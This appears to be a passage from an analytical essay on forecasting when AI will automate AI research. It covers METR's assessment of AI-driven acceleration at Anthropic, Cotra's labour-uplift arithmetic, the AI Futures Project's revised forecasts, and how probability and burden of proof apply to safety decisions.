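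A safer floor is a task that the milestone includes by definition. Full automation of AI R&D requires AIs to do all the ideation, including coming up with evaluations that researchers find useful, and in METR's November tests they came up with none. Those models therefore fell short, and we can conclude this without a scale or a conversion into hours. But METR has no series of past scores on that task to extrapolate, so the result doesn't indicate whether the first useful design is three months or three years away. The long record is for software tasks, where AIs have come much closer to the levels that forecasters once thought safely out of reach.

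## When AI begins to speed up AI research

A trend is likely to continue only while its causes stay stable. Time horizons and benchmark scores rose steadily while AI companies hired researchers, bought computing power and improved their methods at fairly steady rates, and the quality of the latest AI had little effect on any of these. Once AIs do a substantial share of the research, a better AI helps find the next improvement sooner. A slope fitted to the earlier years will then be too low, unless something else slows progress.

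A short formula shows when this feedback makes progress accelerate. Let A be the efficiency of a company's methods, meaning how much ability it gets from a given amount of computing power, and suppose that

growth rate of A = c × L^a / A^b

Here L is research labour, a sets how much extra labour helps, b sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and c is a constant. When people do all the research, L grows through hiring, which can roughly cancel the growing difficulty and give a steady trend. If AIs do the research and their labour grows in proportion to efficiency, A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(a − b). With a = 0.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes further progress about 1.6 times as fast if b = 0.3, but 37% slower if b = 0.7.

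Feedback therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration. But a forecaster who extends the old trend assumes either that AIs still do too little research to affect it, which seemed safe to assume in 2025, or that improvements get harder fast enough to cancel out the AIs' help.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks trying to measure AI's effect on research at Anthropic, and published its findings on 5 November in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment. Its staff saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to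 try the models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumed spread of task difficulty and other choices in the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

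Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said the biggest was probably hiring. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they tried far more ideas with AI's help. AIs were not yet making highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers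 saw "signs of life" suggesting this could happen soon.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The largest remaining piece of evidence is the benchmark analysis, which on its own would support anything from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold. The twofold estimate is therefore mostly METR's judgement of unpublished evidence, and METR admitted that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

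Anthropic's private figures give the estimate some support. In a public document in August, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

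### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

The day after METR's report came out, Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. She took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra measures overall capability by effective compute, the product of training compute and the gains from better methods, which Anthropic has called compute multipliers. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Let g be the growth rate of training compute, s the old growth rate of the compute multipliers, and k the factor by which the multipliers' growth speeds up. Then

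g + k × s = 2 × (g + s), so k = 2 + g/s

If compute and methods used to contribute equally, k is 3. With the rates in Thomas Kwa's model, where compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, k is 2.6. Cotra estimated k at about 2.5 to 3, then used a range of 2 to 3 because the acceleration might be smaller than twofold and AI might explain only part of it.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally and that more of one can make up for less of the other (a Cobb-Douglas function), so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute is growing as usual, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. With an exponent of 0.7 on labour instead of 0.5, it would take 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour, and with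 an exponent of 0.3, 10 to 39 times as much.

Researchers would need to be four to nine times as fast to double the pace at the start. Sustaining that pace would take more and more help from AI, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. Cotra guessed that after several months researchers might need to be about ten times as fast, though she called the figure very uncertain. For a company that started at 6.25 (the square of 2.5), an increase to ten would mean that improvements had become about a quarter harder to find than they would have been at the old pace.

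Ten times the labour in this sense means more than giving each researcher ten assistants, since a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff had reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but by emoji vote in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

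### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect, by default, that AI will speed researchers up more and more as it improves. She writes that if this acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people) within a year.

A made-up example shows how compounding can produce such an early date. Suppose AI made two years' worth of progress in the past year, measured at the old pace, and needs another ten years' worth to reach superintelligence. The table compares three rules for what happens to the pace each time AI gains another two years' worth.

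| Pace, as a multiple of the old one | Progress in the next 12 months | Time to make ten years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 2 years' worth | 5 years |
| Rises by one each time (3, 4, 5 ...) | 3.3 years' worth | 26 months |
| Doubles each time (4, 8, 16 ...) | no limit | just under 12 months |

Only the last rule gives a date within a year, and it can't hold for long, because after exactly 12 months it predicts infinite progress. All three rules fit the past year's doubled pace. The choice between them depends on a and b, the exponents for labour and for the growing difficulty of research.

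Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on compounding, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast of superintelligence by November 2027. But she thought the evidence behind it, METR's report, was the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and that, taken naively, it pointed to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

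The AI Futures Project responded on 10 November with new forecasts for its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone. Lifland and colleagues first calculated that if AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it makes progress 1.7 times as fast if the shares multiply, or 1.8 times if they add. They used 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

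Other forecasters had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

The group then tried several ways of predicting when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival of SAR |
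|---|---|
| Extend AIs' recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of AI improving its own software | sometime in 2027 |
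| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at deciding which experiments are worth running. The straight-line extrapolation assumes that AIs' taste keeps improving at the recent pace. Its 2027 date therefore depends on how good their taste is now and how good it has to be, but not on compounding. Davidson's model gives its date only by assuming that better software can keep progress accelerating without more hardware.

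After adjusting these results by judgement, all the forecasters expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The agreement between methods is weak evidence because nearly all the methods use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic's staff.

Kokotajlo's version of the filtered model also treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as certain, discarding more than 96% of the runs and keeping only those that were already unusually fast. If METR was eight times as likely to find a doubled pace when AI's effect had passed 1.7 as when it was smaller, a forecaster who trusted the old model should raise the probability that the effect had passed 1.7 from 4% to only 25%. In the retained runs, AIs in September also typically had the research taste of a median researcher, which is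 hard to reconcile with METR's November test, where researchers found none of the AIs' designs for new evaluations useful. The forecast moved later when the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error in both the model's inputs and its equations, but they called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The first likely explanation they list is coding by AIs that are close to the Automated Coder level. They also inferred that each index point must recently have multiplied uplift by more than it used to. Filtering the runs is a sensible repair if only an input was wrong, but if the equations were wrong, the February date may be wrong too.

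### Other lines through the same points

The most important objection to the benchmark evidence is that a different history could have produced the same scores. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) notes that when the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, most of the acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, and the two doublings do not combine into a fourfold speedup for the industry's best models. Anthropic may just have been late to benefit from large-scale reasoning training.

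This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies, since their earlier speed-up is already part of the baseline. METR would reply that causes other than AI probably did help start the acceleration, but that AI explains most of it now. The public can't judge this reply because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The next year may show which explanation is right, because late reasoning training would lift Anthropic to a new steady pace, whereas AI speeding up AI research should keep raising that pace.

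Another possibility is that one new family of models produced a jump. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line for Anthropic's earlier leading models, whose scores had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the same line. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview was a larger type of model, so the jump may be temporary, with progress slowing again once later models' computing power is back on trend.

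Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos followed by the old pace, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A jump combined with a smaller acceleration still fits well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart this way and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. METR's statement about training compute may not exclude this, because compute can jump once without growing faster afterwards. dprkay guesses that the pace is now about double the old one but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026.

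An overall trend can also accelerate without any of its parts doing so. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic roughly tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Such acceleration stops when the faster company makes up nearly all of the total.

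### Experiments still take computing power

Under Cotra's square-root formula, adding labour can speed up discovery without limit. That may overstate the effect, since a researcher who can set up an experiment in minutes may still wait days for the result. Suppose half the time needed to find an improvement is spent waiting for computers, and AI can't shorten that wait. Researchers who do the rest of the work ten times as fast would then make discoveries only 1.8 times as fast, and even a hundredfold speedup in that work would not quite double the rate of discovery. Cotra's formula would give 3.2-fold and tenfold increases in these two cases, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

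METR's estimate already rules out some versions of this bottleneck. If AI alone has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, the first step of Cotra's arithmetic, with Kwa's growth rates, implies that methods are improving 2.1 times as fast. Unavoidable waiting must then take up less than half the time, because waiting for half the time would limit the speedup to 2-fold. If waiting takes up 30%, the rate of discovery can never rise more than 3.3-fold, however fast researchers become, so progress could double and then stop accelerating.

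*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most relevant evidence on the question, but Anthropic redacted the details. Costs could also become a limit. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the top tenth of its researchers by AI use had reached about $7,500 worth of AI output a day in August, double the figure from five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings.

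### How much faster researchers are

Direct measurements of uplift have been far below tenfold. In METR's early 2025 trial, AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower. METR then began a larger trial, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls that trial's results unreliable, mainly because many programmers refused to work without AI.

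Surveys give higher figures but have their own problems. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR expects reports of speed to overstate the gain in value, and it has tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's survey of its own staff and concluded that the results offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

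Counting code avoids asking people for their opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that eight times the code would still make researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with him.

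METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The study doesn't compare AI with no AI, and it covers one task whose result is easy to measure. But it shows uplift rising from one model to the next without relying on the researchers' impressions of their own speed.

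Cotra derived her tenfold estimate from METR's finding about overall progress, so if the self-reports are exaggerated, the estimate loses a confirmation but not its basis. Her arithmetic can also be reversed to estimate overall progress from the uplift to labour. With Kwa's growth rates and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, threefold labour makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and the survey's 1.4 to 2 makes it only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Accepting the lower uplift figures therefore means accepting either a smaller acceleration or a smaller role for AI in it. In April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff work even four times as fast, which is now the bottom of Cotra's range for what it took to double progress. He wrote that he would radically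 shorten his timelines if he came to believe in a fourfold speedup.

### Extrapolating the acceleration

Extrapolating the acceleration is statistically less reliable than extrapolating the trend. The slope is estimated from changes in scores and the acceleration from changes in the slope, so noise in the scores affects the acceleration estimate more. METR has measured one change of slope, at one company, over one year. If the pace rose by some factor last year and rises by the same factor again, next year's pace will be the original pace multiplied by the square of that factor. METR's alternative analyses put the factor between 1.1 and 2.9, so next year's pace would be between 1.2 and 8.4 times the original. If the present pace continues instead, the range is 1.1 to 2.9 times the original.

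METR's own time horizons, the measure forecasters have used most, don't clearly show a doubled pace either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a five-hour horizon in late 2025. A year of growth at the 4.3-month doubling time that METR estimated in January would have raised the horizon to about 35 hours. It would have reached about 75 hours if the industry had become 1.4 times as fast, and about 240 if it had become twice as fast. METR measured roughly 40. The possible 2.3-fold error in human completion times is large enough to allow for 75 hours but not 240. A doubling at Anthropic remains possible, because these horizons cover models from several companies, METR changed its tasks during the year, and Anthropic's best models may be unreleased.

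The case for further acceleration therefore rests on its cause. Forecasters extended the old trend without a good explanation of why it was so steady, whereas there is a clear reason for AIs to speed up the research that produces better AIs, and METR concluded from what it saw inside Anthropic that they are doing so. Forecasters can infer the direction of the effect from this cause, but not how fast it will grow. That depends on how much experiments hold researchers back and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and there is little public evidence about either.

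This uncertainty weakens a claim that a milestone won't arrive by a given date more than it weakens a broad forecast. Starting from 40-hour tasks in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months puts tasks of one working year (2,000 hours) about 20 months away, in the middle of 2028. If the pace doubles, they are 10 months away, in September 2027. A forecaster who wants to rule out year-long tasks in 2027 now needs a reason other than the old trend to think that the pace won't double.

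## How confident to be when a milestone becomes possible within months

In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AIs would fully automate AI R&D by the end of the year. A few other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had made her software forecasts look too low, she again thought 10% was about right. She considered full automation a lot more likely in the next three or five years than in 2026, because automation that soon would take surprising progress in research judgement and creativity, where AIs still seemed worse than people. But for the first time she didn't see "any solid trend we can extrapolate to say it won't happen soon".

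Her estimate had barely changed. The 10% covered eleven and a half months in January and ten months in March, so the implied chance per month rose by only about 15%. The trend had supported a probability well below 10%, but she could no longer rely on it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then working for the US government, reached much the same view that month. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin quotes him as writing that there were no longer strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI wasn't coming soon, and that "we" were "flying blind".

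### Possible, likely and unknown

Cotra's statement that no trend excludes the milestone does not imply that the milestone is likely, or that nobody knows anything about when it will come. A milestone that no trend excludes could still have a probability of 2% or 60%. Calling it likely means putting it above 50%, and Cotra gave it a 10% chance of happening in 2026. She had reasons to prefer 10% to 50%, and to think 2029 more likely than 2026, which she could not have had if forecasters knew nothing. She thought it took an aggressive reading of the evidence to expect AIs to automate even software engineering within the year, and AI research involves more than software.

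Christiano also said that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends, although "flying blind" sounds closer to knowing nothing. A trend can be too weak to rule out next year and still give some idea of which years are more probable.

As of 5 December 2026, no AI company is known to have fully automated AI R&D. METR thought even Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't do it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Even if Claude needed no help with those, people would still lead the other 74%. A company could reach the milestone with an unreleased model before outsiders heard about it, but METR saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models in the autumn and found that the company's AIs still fell short.

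### When the required level is uncertain

The rule-out formula treats the required level T as a known number. Suppose instead that a forecaster's best guess for T is one working year (2,000 hours), with a standard deviation of three doublings, or a factor of eight. The forecaster gives about a two-thirds chance that T lies between 250 and 16,000 hours. The time horizon starts at 5 hours and doubles three times a year.

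Going from 5 hours to 2,000 takes 8.6 doublings, so after t years the chance that the horizon has passed the required level is

P(passed after t years) = Φ((3t − 8.6) / 3)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The horizon starts 2.9 standard deviations below the best guess and rises by one standard deviation a year.

| Year | Horizon at the end of the year | Chance of having passed T by then | Chance of passing T during the year, if it hasn't happened before |
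|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 hours | 3% | 3% |
| Second | 320 hours | 19% | 16% |
| Third | 2,560 hours | 55% | 44% |
| Fourth | 20,480 hours | 87% | 71% |

A forecaster who was certain that T was exactly 2,000 hours would rule the milestone out for almost 35 months and then expect it immediately. When T is uncertain, no single date marks that switch. The prediction "It won't happen this year" is safe in the first year, wrong about one time in six in the second, and not much better than a coin toss in the third. The trend continues at the same rate throughout the table, but the prediction becomes less reliable because the horizon keeps moving into the range where T might be.

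The example starts from METR's figure for the end of 2025, and its figure of 40 hours for the end of 2026 matches what METR found in November. On these assumptions, the 16% figure therefore applies to 2027.

The standard deviation is the assumption that most affects how gradual the change is. The next table keeps everything else the same.

| Standard deviation of T | First year | Second year | Third year |
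|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling | practically 0% | 0.4% | 64% |
| Three doublings | 3% | 16% | 44% |
| Five doublings | 9% | 19% | 33% |

A forecaster who knows T to within about one doubling can confidently rule out the first two years, but then has to change their forecast abruptly. A less certain forecaster can't rule out even the first year, but has less reason to expect the milestone in the third. Real forecasters are more like the second. In the forecast published with *AI 2027*, Nikola Jurkovic's range for the horizon needed to match a superhuman coder implies a standard deviation of about three doublings, and Eli Lifland's implies more than five.

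The same method gives a rough check on Cotra's 10%, though she reached it another way. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours in March, with ten months to go, the method puts the chance of passing T in 2026 at a little under 5%. Starting from 66 hours, the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, it gives 17%, so her figure is between the two.

### Updating when nothing happens

The forecast probability that an event will happen by a deadline should fall as the deadline approaches without the event, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the monthly hazard rate h is constant, the chance of no event in ten months is (1 − h)^10. A 10% forecast for those ten months makes this chance 90%, which gives a hazard rate of about 1.05% a month. After five months without the event,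 the chance that it happens in the remaining five is 1 − √0.9, or about 5%.

Someone who goes from 10% to 5% in this way still sees a 10% chance over the next ten months. Their estimate fell because less time remained before the deadline, not because they had become more sceptical. By 5 December, the same constant rate gave a chance of about 0.9% for the rest of 2026, before accounting for METR's findings about the newest models.

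A constant hazard rate suits AI less well than radioactive decay, because AI improves during the wait. If the rate climbs steadily from zero, only a quarter of the total risk falls in the first half of the period, so five months without the milestone lower the 10% to about 8%, rather than the 5% that a constant rate would give. In the example with an uncertain T, a first year without the milestone shows that T was not between 5 and 40 hours, which is mildly reassuring. But by then the horizon has grown eightfold, and the chance for the coming year has risen from 3% to 16%. The milestone's absence last year is therefore not a sound reason to think it less likely this year.

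A single year without automation is also very weak evidence of who forecast well. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance of automation gave a 90% chance of no automation, and one who gave 1% gave a 99% chance of none. When nothing happens, the odds in favour of the more sceptical forecaster improve by a factor of 99/90, or 1.1. Someone who trusted both equally beforehand should now trust the sceptic 52% to 48%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 32 independent forecasts of this kind, all with the same outcome. If AIs did automate AI research in 2026, that one event would move the odds tenfold towards the forecaster who said 10%. AIs will almost certainly not automate AI research this year, and this shouldn't count much against Cotra's forecast.

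A lack of public reports can be stronger evidence when the event would have been hard to miss. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR accepted that the risk was very low partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. Suppose a reviewer gives a 5% chance that a model has this ability, and an 80% chance that users would have noticed and reported it by now if it did. The lack of reports then lowers the 5% to about 1%. If only a company's own staff can use the model, the chance of a public report might be 20%, and the lack of one lowers the 5% only to about 4%. A lack of reports is therefore reassuring about models that millions of people have tried, but provides little reassurance about the unreleased models that would automate AI research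 first.

### What forecasters use instead of a trend

Forecasters who can't use a trend usually turn to a list of things AIs still do badly. Wiblin's list includes generalising far beyond the training data, learning from few examples and having original insights. He admits that nobody knows how many of these AI research requires. AIs might need the insight of a star researcher, or they might manage by being adequate at some parts of the job and very fast and numerous.

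Anthropic has published one of the few measurements of research judgement. It selected cases where its researchers later thought they had taken a wrong direction, and in 64% of them Claude Mythos would have suggested a better one. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, AIs suggested something better only 20% of the time. AIs also judged the suggestions, although they could see how each line of work had turned out. The 20% figure is more useful for forecasting, because an AI that replaces researchers has to match their good decisions as well as catch their bad ones. If Anthropic repeated the test with each new model, forecasters would have the trend for judgement they have lacked so far.

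Arguments that a milestone is far off because AIs lack some skill have a poor recent record. A missing skill is good evidence about what AIs can do this month but much weaker evidence about what they will be able to do next year. In October 2025, a common view in the industry was that AIs couldn't take over significant jobs until they became a hundred times more reliable, could keep learning on the job, or had some new architecture. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought that making them work would take another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By then programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, though as far as Wiblin could tell, there had been no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. In July, Wiblin said he was a little surprised that AIs hadn't achieved more in mathematics, and the proof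 of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later.

Forecasting from base rates doesn't require judgements about particular skills, but the result depends on when one starts counting. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first occurrence next year as 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. Counting from 1956, when a summer workshop gave the field its name, to the end of 2025 gives 70 years without automated AI research, and so a 1.4% chance for 2026. One could also start in 2023, on the grounds that nobody had a model worth trying before GPT-4. Three years without success give a 20% chance, about 14 times as high, and both calculations are correct.

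Expert surveys also give unstable forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss the latest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. The median year by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Yet the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by ten to 15 years, so wording can matter as much as what researchers learned between the two surveys. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often disagree widely.

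Even evidence from inside the companies, which should be the best available, leaves much uncertain. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, it had far more of this evidence than any other outsider, yet it reported that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of it. METR's access removed some uncertainty about what was happening at Anthropic but much less about what would happen next.

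Forecasts built from these materials change quickly. In January, Wiblin would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI R&D in 2027 and thought that 2028 would require surprising breakthroughs. By July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029, and by November Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027. When careful people change their forecasts this much in a few months, someone who says 10% could easily have said 5% or 20% on another day. The estimate still helps distinguish a real possibility from a remote one, but it is too imprecise to support a plan that works at 10% and fails at 20%.

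### Four positions on a near date

Cotra's low but real probability fits what AIs could and couldn't do in March. They had written a C compiler and completed other well-specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months, but they were still worse than human researchers at deciding what to investigate. Nobody had measured how fast this gap was closing, yet a forecast of 1% required near certainty that it wouldn't close within ten months, and a forecast of 50% required expecting AIs to close it at a speed nobody had observed. Cotra's forecast is hard to prove wrong because it gives a 90% chance that the year will pass without the milestone, and critics may reasonably want more from a forecast.

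A sceptic can accept Cotra's statement about trends and reply that failing to rule out a milestone is not evidence for it. When METR's tests became too easy, forecasters learned less about the strongest models, but the models didn't get any stronger. The uncertain-level example supports the sceptic. With a known horizon of 12 hours in March, the chance of passing T by the end of the year was about 4.5%. Adding an error in the horizon as wide as the upper half of METR's interval raises that chance to only about 5.6%, because the forecaster was already much less sure of T than of the horizon. Saturation can therefore invalidate a strict proof that a milestone is out of reach while adding only about one percentage point to its probability.

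The sceptic's reply leaves out some evidence from early 2026, however. At one doubling every four months, the horizon should have been about 7.7 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, which would have put the chance at about 3%. The measured horizon was 12 hours, which was evidence of faster progress and raised the chance by half. Wiblin also gives sceptics two arguments that are stronger than a point of logic. Progress in mathematics and coding may not carry over to work whose results are hard to check, and a shortage of chips might hold progress to about twice its old speed even at a company that had replaced all its researchers. Anyone who wants to say 1% needs reasons like these to expect a late date, because the failure of the trend is no more a reason for a low number than for a high one.

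The AI Futures Project makes a much bolder claim than Cotra did in March, because it treats 2027 as the central estimate for the Superhuman AI Researcher, not just as a year that can't be ruled out. Its best argument is that METR's report provided a new kind of evidence, a measured acceleration along with a cause, which was that AIs were doing more of the research. In the example, the chance of passing T in the second year is 16% if the horizon doubles three times, but 53% if the pace doubles and the horizon doubles six times. Someone who accepts that Anthropic's research is going twice as fast, and expects the whole industry's horizons to follow, can therefore reach a central date in 2027 without changing their view of T. Someone who gives this only even odds gets about 35%. The case for 2027 is a reasonable inference from one assessment of one company, and the next assessment should strengthen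 or weaken it a great deal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, took the most radical position in 2017, long before METR had a trend to extend. In his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued that major inventions often seem decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to the people building them. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two answers, which were much more tentative than its statements that human-level AI was far away. He thought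 that if experts can't say which modest results are more than two years off, they have no basis for confidence about the distant ones.

On this view, forecasters never had a solid trend that could rule out the milestone, so Cotra didn't lose one in March 2026. The main weakness was always T, which nobody had measured. Yudkowsky was right about that, and the forecasters' own ranges for T, some spanning four orders of magnitude, support him.

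But the stories about Wright and Fermi are weak evidence for his argument, since they are memorable because the inventions arrived. A fair test would also count the technologies that experts called distant and that stayed distant, which the essay doesn't do. Forecasters can also confidently rule out a milestone when T is uncertain, if the gap is big enough. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, which is 15 doublings below 2,000 hours. With three doublings a year and the example's standard deviation of three, the chance of passing T within a year was about 0.003%. Doubling the forecaster's uncertainty about T raises that chance to just under 2%. To get to 10%, the forecaster would have to believe that time horizons had almost no bearing on the automation of research. So forecasters could use the trend to confidently rule out the milestone in 2023, though with less confidence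 than the 0.003% figure suggests, and Cotra was right to describe the loss of that ability as new.

### The burden of proof in safety decisions

A forecaster who gives a milestone 10% expects it not to happen, but a company that has to decide on precautions also has to consider how bad it would be to be wrong. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability p of needing it satisfies

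p > C / L

If the loss is 50 times as large as the cost of the precaution, the threshold is 2%. People who say 10%, 20% and 50% should then all want the precaution, so their disagreement about the date makes no practical difference. A disagreement between 10% and 1% does matter, because 1% is below the threshold. A safety decision therefore often depends on whether anyone can justify a probability below the threshold, as rule-out arguments used to do.

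Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to military planning, where governments prepare for an invasion or a terrorist attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend deciding in advance which observations should make planners reconsider, such as AIs completing weeks-long software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first has arguably happened already, at least for software that AIs can check easily. If Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's development tasks, the second is about halfway to its threshold.

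In August 2026 Anthropic published *Risk Report*, its argument that its models were safe enough, covering February to July. The report was 186 pages long, according to a summary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, where models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend could do great damage. It also rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

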